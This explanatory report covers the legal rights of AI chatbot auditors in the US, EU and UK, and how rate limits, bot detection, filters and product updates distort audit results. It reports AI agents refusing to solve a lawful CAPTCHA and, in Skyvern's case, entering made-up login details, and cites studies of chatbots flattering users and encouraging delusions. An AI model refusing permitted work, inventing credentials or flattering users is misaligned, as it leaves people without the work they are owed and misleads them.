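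That argument is weaker against a clause that restricts publication itself. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers named a source after promising not to, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't bar his claim. Breyer distinguished the case because the newspapers broke their promise by publishing, whereas CCDH's alleged breach was the scraping. If a court read SpaceXSI's terms literally, as requiring permission to use Grok's replies, publishing them without permission would be the breach, and SpaceXSI could cite *Cohen*. It would still have to explain why a company's standard terms should be treated like a newspaper's promise to a particular person.

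Auditors probably have little to fear from claims for direct costs. A chatbot uses computing power for each reply, so the company can point to an expense that doesn't depend on publication, but answering 500 questions costs little, and a subscriber has paid for the service. Alsup's copyright reasoning might also help. OpenAI and Anthropic assign users whatever rights they have in the replies, so they would be trying to restrict copying of text whose rights they had given away.

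A company could also avoid having to prove its loss by setting the damages in the contract. Under X's terms since 2024, anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million. CCDH's 9,615 tweets would fall far below that threshold. Courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, but the auditor would have to pay a lawyer to argue that.

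### Why a threat can still end a study

CCDH won quickly by the standards of US litigation, but it was still defending the case more than three years after X filed it. Breyer recognized the imbalance between the two sides and suspected that X wanted to amend its complaint partly to make CCDH spend more. But he rejected CCDH's argument that the cost of litigation was itself a reason to dismiss. He wrote that a large company may sue a small nonprofit as long as it has a proper claim.

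Media Matters, another nonprofit, has fared worse. In November 2023 it reported that X was showing big brands' advertisements next to neo-Nazi posts. X sued, and its complaint attacked the test method, which resembles a sock-puppet audit. X said Media Matters had used an account that followed extremists and large brands, and had kept refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared.

X pursued its claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters asked a court to consolidate them in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). The Ninth Circuit decided this was too late. It lifted an order blocking X's lawsuit in Ireland, according to *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025). Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of legal attacks on several fronts. A watchdog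 whose work is available in other countries may have to defend it there, without the protection of the First Amendment or California's anti-SLAPP law.

Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, first reported by Reuters in 2023, which found that they had canceled, stalled or redirected more than 100 studies of X. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them over their findings or data. X had also started charging high prices for data that researchers used to get free, so the lawsuit can't explain all of these changes. People who had run into trouble may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

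Most of this pressure does not appear in court records, so the number of lawsuits against AI auditors is a poor measure of how often companies have discouraged an audit. The public knows about the letter to NYU's researchers and the meeting with AlgorithmWatch because both groups chose to talk about them. A university that receives a similar letter from an AI company may quietly tell its researchers to stop.

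## What rights do auditors have in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A Berlin appeals court enforced this right against X in February 2026. But legislators wrote Article 40 mainly with social media in mind. It covers few AI products, and it doesn't clearly allow anyone to question a chatbot with a script. In the UK, a 2025 law lets ministers create a similar right by regulation but doesn't create one itself.

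### Public data and internal data

The strictest DSA rules apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large" because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Their owners must assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 gives outsiders two ways to study the same risks.

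| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Internal data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, likes, follower counts | Reported content, internal guidelines, results of feature trials |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a research organization |
| Conditions for both | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a request no larger than the research needs | The same |
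| Extra condition | None | A promise to publish the results free of charge |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| Grounds for refusal | The applicant or project doesn't meet the conditions | The company lacks the data, or sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information |

In both cases, the researcher may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would probably struggle to qualify for either kind, even with a good question about such a risk.

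Companies must provide public data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, instructs researchers to check whether public data would be enough before they apply for internal data.

### Applying for internal data

The Commission set out the procedure for internal data in a "delegated act", a supplementary regulation that applied from October 29, 2025. It works as follows:

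1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base or to the regulator in the researcher's own country. The home regulator can only give an opinion.
2. The regulator in the company's country checks the conditions and can ask for more information. It normally has 80 working days.
3. If the application succeeds, the regulator names the applicant a "vetted researcher" and sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
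4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds in the table, and must suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator decides. The company can also ask for mediation.
5. The researcher receives the data on set terms, sometimes only inside a secure computing system. The regulator can withdraw access later, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

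A company therefore can't reject a vetted researcher just because it expects a critical report. Confidentiality could still cause many disputes with AI companies, which may regard hidden instructions and filter settings as trade secrets.

Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides most applications. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe its rejection of their application. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's rejection on February 19, 2026.

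The application failed on five of seven conditions. The team hadn't given enough evidence of its independence, data security, need for the data or plans for publication. Its members did work at universities, but the Irish regulator didn't accept their proof because the documents weren't in one of its official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi had followed standards that had won them research grants. They concluded that an Article 40 application is a legal procedure and that a university's lawyers and security staff should help from the start, but few independent watchdogs have such staff.

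Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by September 16, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarizes a keynote given that day by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU to apply, but they must apply separately for each service they want to compare.

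### Which AI products are covered?

ChatGPT is the only chatbot that the Commission is known to have designated in its own right. The Commission classed it as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the August additions were still the latest on the Commission's list when Peers updated his summary on October 18. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as answer from the model alone. The extra duties, including researcher access, start to apply in January 2027, so nobody could yet use Article 40 against OpenAI in early December 2026.

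It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision doesn't seem to separate search from ordinary chat. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, so it could likewise exclude ordinary chat. But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to the search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may be one of them. If it isn't, a researcher could request data about how ChatGPT picks news sources, but perhaps not about how it replies to a worried patient without searching.

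AI features inside a designated service can come under the DSA without a separate designation. Google Search was already designated when Google added AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its results. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that Google filed a risk assessment before launching them in the EU. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that Italy's regulator asked the Commission in April 2026 to investigate AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode after newspaper publishers complained. By the same reasoning, the DSA applies more readily to Grok's public account on X than to Grok's separate app.

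AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin nonprofit that ended its Instagram study in 2021, made one of the first requests for internal data about an AI feature. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this research, but AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and Weller later said that regulators had not approved anyone.

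Article 40 gives auditors no rights over chatbots outside these categories. Their makers can refuse requests for data for any reason, and auditors who test them are subject to the same terms of service as everyone else. These chatbots include Claude and the separate Grok app, unless the Commission designates them.

### What Article 40 could add to a chatbot audit

Even for ChatGPT, the right to public data may give auditors little access. Researchers can collect the posts a social network displays, but ChatGPT shows each reply only to the person who asked for it, and the replies an auditor needs don't exist until someone types the questions. An auditor could argue that an answer is publicly accessible if anyone can get it by asking. OpenAI could reply that Article 40 gives access to existing data, not to a service that produces more. The cases against X concerned ordinary posts and didn't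 test either argument.

Internal data could be more useful, because it might explain things that outside tests can't. A vetted researcher could ask how often ChatGPT searches the web before answering health questions, which sites it cites most, or which users were in an undisclosed trial group. According to Bruns, researchers asked for data on such trials when the EU was drafting the delegated act. An auditor with this data would still need to send prompts to find out what answers a particular kind of user receives.

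### The fine against X

The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on December 5, 2025. It fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, for its paid "blue checkmark" and for its poor advertising archive (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests for public data, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering's *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026).

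The Commission also objected to X's terms of service because they barred researchers from collecting public information independently, including by scraping (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In the United States, the worst outcome for a company that bans scraping is that it can't enforce the ban, but in the EU a very large service that applies such a ban to qualifying researchers may be breaking the law. OpenAI's European terms also ban automated extraction, so the same question could arise once its new duties apply. The answer would again depend on whether chatbot replies count as public data.

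X had 90 working days to fix its researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X has challenged the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court.

### Suing X in Berlin

Researchers can go to court without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, has sued X twice for access to public data, with help from the German civil-rights group GFF.

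The first case concerned the German federal election of February 2025. The Berlin Regional Court initially ordered X to provide the data, according to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*. X objected and asked for several judges to be removed from the case, and one was removed. The election took place before the dispute ended. In May the court lifted its order because DRI hadn't shown enough urgency, but it accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported. German courts often refuse emergency orders to applicants who wait more than a month or two.

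DRI moved faster before Hungary's election of April 2026. On November 5, 2025, it applied to X for six months of data to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference. X refused on December 12, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the regional court dismissed the case, ruling that DRI had to sue in Ireland, where X has its EU base.

The Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) reversed that decision on February 17. It held that paragraph 12 gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, and that DRI could sue in Berlin because it would do the research there. X had called DRI "an activist organisation with political objectives" and argued that only individuals could be researchers. The court rejected both objections, since the DSA lets civil society groups do research and having political goals doesn't disqualify them.

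The court ordered X to provide posts, interactions and public account information until June 30, 2026, without a quota. The order took effect immediately, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). The court also thought researchers should not have to apply more than a few weeks before they want access to begin.

This is the strongest court ruling for independent researchers so far in Europe, but it was an emergency order about one election. Other German courts can disagree about where researchers may sue, and courts elsewhere in the EU aren't bound by it. Researchers will also find it harder to show urgency when their data wouldn't become useless after a fixed date, as in a study of whether a chatbot flatters patients.

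### When copyright law overrides the terms

EU copyright law can also override some contract terms. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, research organizations may copy works for computer analysis ("text and data mining") if they have lawful access to them, and a company's terms can't remove this right. A second exception covers everyone else, including journalists and businesses, but copyright owners can opt out of it and contracts can restrict it.

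Suppose a university team wants to collect the news articles a chatbot cites and compare them with its summaries. The research exception would let the team copy the articles for this analysis, even if a news site's terms forbid mining. The site wouldn't have to remove its rate limits or bot filter, because the directive lets copyright owners protect the security of their systems.

*Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) suggests that the exception is less useful for the chatbot's own replies. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared air fares using data from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on an older EU law that gives lawful users of a database some rights that a contract cannot remove.

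The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected Ryanair's flight data. The EU Court of Justice held that the users' rights therefore didn't apply either, so Ryanair could restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

Oddly, a company can therefore have more power over data it doesn't own than over data it does. In California, Judge Alsup reached nearly the opposite result when he stopped X from using its terms to control posts that belonged to its users. The Ryanair case concerned an older directive, but the same reasoning could apply to chatbots. If nobody owns copyright in a chatbot's reply, an auditor doesn't need a copyright exception to copy it, and so can't use the exception to escape a contractual ban on scripts. The auditor would need another argument, such as one based on a national rule against unfair contract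 terms.

### Personal data

An auditor who collects information about identifiable people must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies to a small nonprofit as well as Facebook, and a name or username is enough to make data personal. The UK has a very similar law.

The auditor needs a legal basis for collecting the data, such as consent. A researcher can also rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, and a public university may be able to rely on its public task. Facebook's complaint that AlgorithmWatch's add-on collected posts from people who had not consented was therefore serious but not conclusive.

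Stricter rules protect information about health, political opinions, religion and sexuality. Researchers must also collect no more personal data than they need, keep it secure and normally tell people that they have it. The law relaxes this last duty if contacting thousands of people would take disproportionate effort. Researchers must complete a written assessment before starting a project that poses a high risk to people. National laws contain further exemptions for research and journalism, which vary by country.

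The burden depends heavily on the design of the audit. An audit that uses a script to simulate a patient collects almost no personal data. One that asks a chatbot about real politicians does collect personal data, because the replies may contain claims about them, some false. Donated conversations are the most sensitive, because a volunteer can consent to sharing their own medical history but cannot consent for a sister or colleague whose illness they described.

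### What the AI Act gives outside testers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI more directly than the DSA, but has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must give technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and some information to businesses that build on the models. An outside auditor gets only what the company publishes, including a summary of its training data.

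The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to test them for systemic risks, a term with a narrower meaning than in the DSA. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Anyone can report a suspected breach to a national authority, so an auditor can send in evidence, but can't use the Act to demand access to a model or permission to run a script.

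The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Their access includes the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies also promise not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules for what they find. A company may ask evaluators to delay publication, but normally for no more than 30 business days.

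OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. For the evaluators who get access, the code's promises address several problems that auditors face under ordinary terms of service, including suspension and the risk that a company will train on their test questions.

But the companies choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves. The promise not to retaliate most naturally covers those evaluators, not an outsider who opens an account. The code also focuses on models and severe risks, mainly chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A team studying whether a health chatbot treats poor patients differently would need to test the finished product, and its subject probably isn't among those risks.

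### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the DSA became law, so British users' data comes under different rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The regulations could set out who qualifies, how researchers apply and how the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the rules. Ministers must consult before making them, and the Act sets no deadline. Until the regulations exist, researchers cannot legally require a company to provide the information.

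In a July 2025 report, Ofcom described three ways to improve researchers' access. The government could clarify the existing law, impose new duties on companies that a regulator would enforce, or set up an independent body to manage access. The third option would spare researchers from negotiating with each company, but it would need funding.

The power covers services that fall under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that these include chatbots that search several websites or let users share content with one another. A chatbot that only answers its user in private could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap for illegal content. That change wouldn't by itself give researchers any data.

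UK copyright law has its own exception for text and data analysis. It covers noncommercial research on works that the researcher can lawfully access, and contract terms can't override it. Unlike the EU's research exception, it isn't limited to research organizations, so an unaffiliated researcher can use it. It has the same weakness as the EU exception when nobody owns the copyright in an AI system's replies.

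The Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses a greater risk. It makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorization, punishable by up to two years in prison. Whether access is authorized depends on the consent of whoever controls the computer, and no British ruling protects auditors as *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* do in the United States. A prosecutor could argue that the terms of service define the limits of the company's consent. An auditor with an ordinary account could answer that the company consented to the access and objected only to the use of a script.

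Security researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defense. A government review led by Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, recommended one in 2023. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. Like the US Justice Department's policy on security research, such a defense would probably not cover tests for bias, unless Parliament defines "vulnerability" more broadly than the security industry usually does.

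## How do rate limits and bot detection restrict what an audit can measure?

Rate limits and bot detection make audits smaller and slower, and they can also bias the results. An auditor can calculate how much precision a smaller sample loses. Bias is harder to notice because these controls block some questions, accounts and websites more often than others, and the answers the auditor still receives look normal.

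Rate limits and bot detection can also remove whole products from a study. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planned to test what nine AI products remember about their users, but tested only five. They dropped Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable automated testing, and Mistral's chatbot because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. The other two, Meta AI and Perplexity, removed their memory features during the study. The team found that all five remaining products could still disclose some personal details after the user had deleted them, but could not determine whether Grok does the same.

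### Accounts and message caps

When someone opens an account, the company may check an email address, a phone number or a code sent to another device. These checks make it hard for one person to run many accounts, which limits how many users an audit can simulate. Jarin and colleagues were locked out during setup, so they logged in and completed the checks by hand before starting their script. They simulated two people, each with about 83 personal details. Two people are enough to show that a product stores health information, but far too few to show whether it treats rich and poor users differently.

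Message caps slow data collection. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours to collect their data, and usage limits and other constraints spread those hours over two months. They recorded roughly 13,000 conversation turns per product. Even if only half of those were user messages, sending them from one free Mistral account would have taken about 260 days.

Auditors often slow their scripts down to stay within rate limits. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes testing consumer AI products on 268 questions, using an automated browser that waited up to 265 seconds between queries. At the maximum wait, asking every question once takes almost 20 hours.

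Other auditors paste the messages in by hand. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues did this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) to test whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. Research assistants conducted 28 conversations of 20 turns each in the chat window, and the team ran another 28 through the API. The researchers acknowledge that the small number of chat-window conversations limits their statistical analysis.

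### Network addresses and fingerprints

Every request comes from a network address. Bot-detection services can look up who owns the address, roughly where it is, and whether it has sent abusive traffic before. Addresses in data centers attract suspicion because few people browse from them.

Bot detection causes particular trouble for audits that compare countries. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet audits, using proxy servers to make simulated users appear to be in different countries. Some of the servers were not in the country the provider had claimed, and the team suspected that this had led to bans. In Italy, TikTok banned the accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit. If an account on a mislocated server isn't banned, the auditor will record its results under the wrong country.

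To fingerprint a visitor, the server reads the description the browser sends with each request. A script on the page may then check how the browser draws graphics and processes sound, which fonts it has, and whether automation software has left traces. The site can use these signals to admit the visitor, present a challenge, refuse access or serve different content.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser setups. Of the 7,944 sites that gave usable data, 46% checked for at least one signal used only to detect automation. Many sites that check for automation don't block it, but 15% of sites refused the Chromium browser when it ran without a visible window, compared with about 7% for each of the other three setups. Two teams with the same research question could therefore get different samples if they configured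 their browsers differently.

The losses depended heavily on a site's hosting company and hardly at all on its popularity. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% rejected at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5% of those on Google's. An auditor checking a chatbot's summaries against the web pages it cites could therefore lose far more pages from some hosts than from others.

Researchers may not know that a site has blocked them. Of the 110 sites on Akamai's network that refused a browser, 103 sent pages with no recognizable bot-detection message, and such pages look much like ordinary server errors. Gundelach and colleagues also reviewed 81 web-measurement papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% didn't discuss blocking and only 5% gave a figure for it.

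### Behavior and CAPTCHAs

Behavioral detection uses data on what a visitor does over time, such as the pace of requests, mouse movements, typing and the order of pages visited. It may need data on several actions, so a block can come late in a session.

Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, measured how often websites refuse access as a visit continues. On sites where they recorded at least six pages, a standard automated browser was refused on 0.2% of first pages but 10.4% of the next five. The 26 people who browsed some of the same sites were refused on at most 0.4% of later pages. The study attributes the increase mainly to the automation software rather than to unnatural mouse movements, so it is evidence of late blocking but not specifically of behavioral detection. If a chatbot blocked scripts in the same way, an audit of long conversations would lose later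 turns, where sycophancy may build up, while an audit of single questions would be barely affected.

Auditors' precautions can make sessions unnatural. For example, they may wait four minutes between messages, which someone arguing with a chatbot about a symptom doesn't usually do. Wang and colleagues asked every question in a new chat, which kept earlier answers from influencing later ones but isn't how people hold a conversation.

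Even when a site lets an automated browser in, the visit may not resemble a human's. Sakib and colleagues also tested browsers controlled by AI models. Sites rarely refused these browsers, but about half of the tracking companies the browsers recorded didn't appear in human visits to the same pages. The AI browsers stayed on pages longer than people did, and in a separate test one of them explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once.

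Some CAPTCHAs set a task and also check the browser in the background. An unattended audit that meets one may stop until a person steps in. An AI agent running the audit may refuse to solve a CAPTCHA even where software may lawfully do so, as *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports. Claude's browser agent refused to solve one kind of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. When the same kind blocked another agent, Skyvern, it sometimes reloaded the page endlessly or entered made-up login details. An auditor who leaves such an agent unattended could lose data and break rules the audit was meant to respect.

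### Prompt filters and lost accounts

AI companies also use classifiers to flag prohibited prompts and replies, and can withhold answers or close accounts as a result. The subjects a classifier flags can change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks these changes by submitting Wikipedia articles to OpenAI's moderation system and charting the share of articles flagged in each category, such as criminal justice.

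Losing an account partway through a study can distort the remaining results. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' simulated users toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterward. It also flagged the German account as suspicious before the account had completed its four sessions. The German account's videos resembled those of the American comparison accounts more than the videos shown in France, Romania or Ukraine did. The researchers thought the smaller number of videos might explain this resemblance, which a reader could otherwise take as evidence that TikTok shows Germans more American content.

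A platform can also leave an account open but ignore some of its activity. Mosnar and colleagues used their rights under EU privacy law to request TikTok's records of their simulated users. The viewing histories matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, so bot detection may not have been the cause. Whatever the cause, TikTok's recommendation software may never have received the likes and follows whose effect the team was trying to measure.

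### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a health chatbot gives unsafe advice more often to one group of simulated patients than to another. The true failure rates are 20% and 25%. A common approximation for the number of answers needed from each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average failure rate and d is the difference between the groups. The formula gives the audit 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With n answers per group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 times that error. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², which is roughly 16.

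With p = 0.225 and d = 0.05, each group needs about 1,116 answers, or 2,232 in total. The table shows how long this design and three larger ones would take at 150 queries per three hours (the limit Wang and colleagues set for themselves) and at 25 messages a day (the limit for one account).

| Design | Messages | At 150 per three hours | At 25 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% against 25%, asked once | 2,232 | 45 hours | 90 days |
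| The same, repeated five times | 11,160 | 9.3 days | 447 days |
| 20% against 22.5%, asked once | 8,568 | 7.1 days | 343 days |
| 20% against 25%, with ten-message conversations | 22,320 | 18.6 days | 893 days |

These times assume that the script runs without interruption. Wang and colleagues also paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. Repeating questions shows how much the answers vary between runs, but it can't replace asking new ones, because replies to the same question tend to be alike.

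More accounts would shorten the test, where the company's terms allow them.

### When the product changes during the test

The product can change in nine days. Kirgis and colleagues compared API results from the same 14 opening prompts in August and October 2025. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By October the ratio had reversed. The results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing caused the reversal.

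A model's responses can change in the web chat while staying about the same through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models accepted a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, a version of Grok scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5.

A product update during an audit can create a false finding. Suppose a chatbot treats two groups of patients equally, but an update lowers its failure rate from 25% to 20%. If the team tests one group before the update and the other after it, the groups will appear to differ by five points, the difference the audit was designed to detect. Alternating between the groups throughout the test avoids this error, but the overall failure rate will still be an average of two versions of the product.

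Testing at different times can also distort comparisons between products. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by sending matching API and chat prompts within seconds of each other. But on one benchmark they tested two Claude models in March 2026 and a third in late May, so any ranking of the three could partly reflect when each was tested.

### When the missing answers matter most

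Suppose an audit sends a chatbot 1,000 health questions. The chatbot would fail on 10% of the 800 routine questions and 60% of the 200 about suicide or overdoses, so its true failure rate is 20%. If a filter blocks a random half of the sensitive questions because they come from a script, the measured failure rate depends on how the auditor treats the 100 missing answers.

| Treatment of blocked questions | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
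|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 140 | 900 | 15.6% |
| Count them as safe | 140 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Count them as failures | 240 | 1,000 | 24% |

Leaving out the questions that the filter removes makes the chatbot look 4.4 points safer than an identical one without the filter. Asking ten times as many questions wouldn't correct this, because the filter would still remove the same share of sensitive ones.

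The auditor knows only that the failure rate for these 1,000 questions is between 14% and 24%, a range too wide to confirm or rule out a five-point difference. An auditor who knows which questions the filter blocked can calculate the two failure rates separately, 10% and 60%, and weight them by the original 800 and 200 questions. This gives the correct 20%, but only because the filter in this example blocked sensitive questions at random. A real filter might block the most alarming ones, which the chatbot might handle better or worse than the rest.

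An auditor should count a block as a result if the filter would also stop an ordinary patient from getting an answer to the same question, because the block is then part of the product. If the filter stops only scripts, the auditor should record the answer as missing. It can be hard to tell from outside which is the case.

Some recent audits record blocks separately from other outcomes. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) distinguishes pages without an AI summary from pages the researchers couldn't reach. For English searches on Google, it counts 484 pages with a summary, 12 without one and three blocked. The share with a summary is therefore between 97.0% and 97.6%, depending on how many of the blocked pages had one. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), which concerns manipulative website design, separates runs stopped by a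 CAPTCHA or similar barrier from runs in which the AI agent itself failed.

Retrying after a missing answer can introduce another error. In the health audit with the long delays, the script tried each question up to three times if Google showed no AI summary. This is reasonable for judging the summaries' quality, but it would overstate how often users see them. If a summary appeared on 60% of independent attempts, trying up to three times would produce one 94% of the time.

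### Why operators use these controls

Gundelach and colleagues acknowledge that websites use bot detection to prevent scraping and to stop attackers from trying stolen passwords. Social networks also use it against coordinated manipulation campaigns, whose fake accounts can look much like an auditor's sock puppets.

AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI companies, have given websites another reason to block automated traffic. They can slow a site down or take it offline, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation article republished in Techdirt's *Scraping stories*. Publishers also fear losing advertising and licensing income. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the top million websites used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's main crawler to stay away entirely, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*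 (2025). Bot-detection companies now sell tools that block AI scrapers outright. Gundelach and colleagues warn that such defenses also catch researchers who use the same browser software as the scrapers.

An internet standards group is working on a way for bots to identify themselves cryptographically. This could let a website admit a university's script while blocking abusive crawlers. The foundation objects that websites could also use it to shut out critics, competitors or anyone who hasn't paid.

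## Do tests through a developer interface show how the product behaves?

Tests through a developer interface (API) don't reliably show how the product behaves. They measure a model in a configuration the auditor has set up, and several studies have found that the chatbot built on the same model behaves differently. The chatbot often does somewhat worse, but not always, so an auditor can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

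### Why auditors use the API

Auditors have legal and technical reasons to test through the developer interface (API) instead of the chat interface. AI companies let API customers run scripts but forbid this in their consumer terms. Most chat interfaces also don't let users change settings such as temperature, which controls how random a reply is, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for language researchers. Through the API, an auditor can fix the settings, send each question separately and pay only for the text processed.

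The API is also much faster than the chat pages. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 800 grading requests to Claude through Anthropic's half-price batch service and got the results in about 15 minutes. When they tried to automate the chat pages of ChatGPT and Gemini, bot protection stopped them, so they had to enter the prompts by hand.

A plain API request can bypass the hidden instructions, memory, web search and filters that surround the model in a chatbot. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that OpenAI has no API that directly returns what a ChatGPT user would see, so the study had to approximate ChatGPT with the best model OpenAI offered developers.

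Wang and colleagues call the problem one of context validity, the degree to which a result measured in one setting holds in another. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers ask whether a laboratory result holds in ordinary life. A test with realistic questions and tasks can still fail because it ran in the wrong setting.

### The Stanford comparison

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford published what they believe is the first large controlled comparison of AI systems' APIs and chat interfaces. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. They put the same questions from nine benchmarks (standard question sets with known answers) to each system five times through each interface. Six of the benchmarks contain 28,659 questions in total, too many to enter through a chat page, so the team used a published selection of 858.

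The researchers sent matching prompts almost simultaneously, used fresh browser profiles, and switched off memory, chat history and tools. Gemini's web search can't be switched off, so they told Gemini not to search, both in the browser and through the developer interface. The same software scored all of the roughly 102,000 replies. A manual check of 1,280 replies that the software had marked wrong or unreadable agreed with it 98.7% of the time.

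| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | API score (%) | Chat score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 145 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 237 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 93 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 96 | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 154 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| WinoGrande | Working out which of two words fits a blank | 133 | 93.8 | 88.5 |
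| BBQ | Not relying on stereotypes | 200 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 200 | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever asks | 100 pairs | 79.1 | 67.2 |

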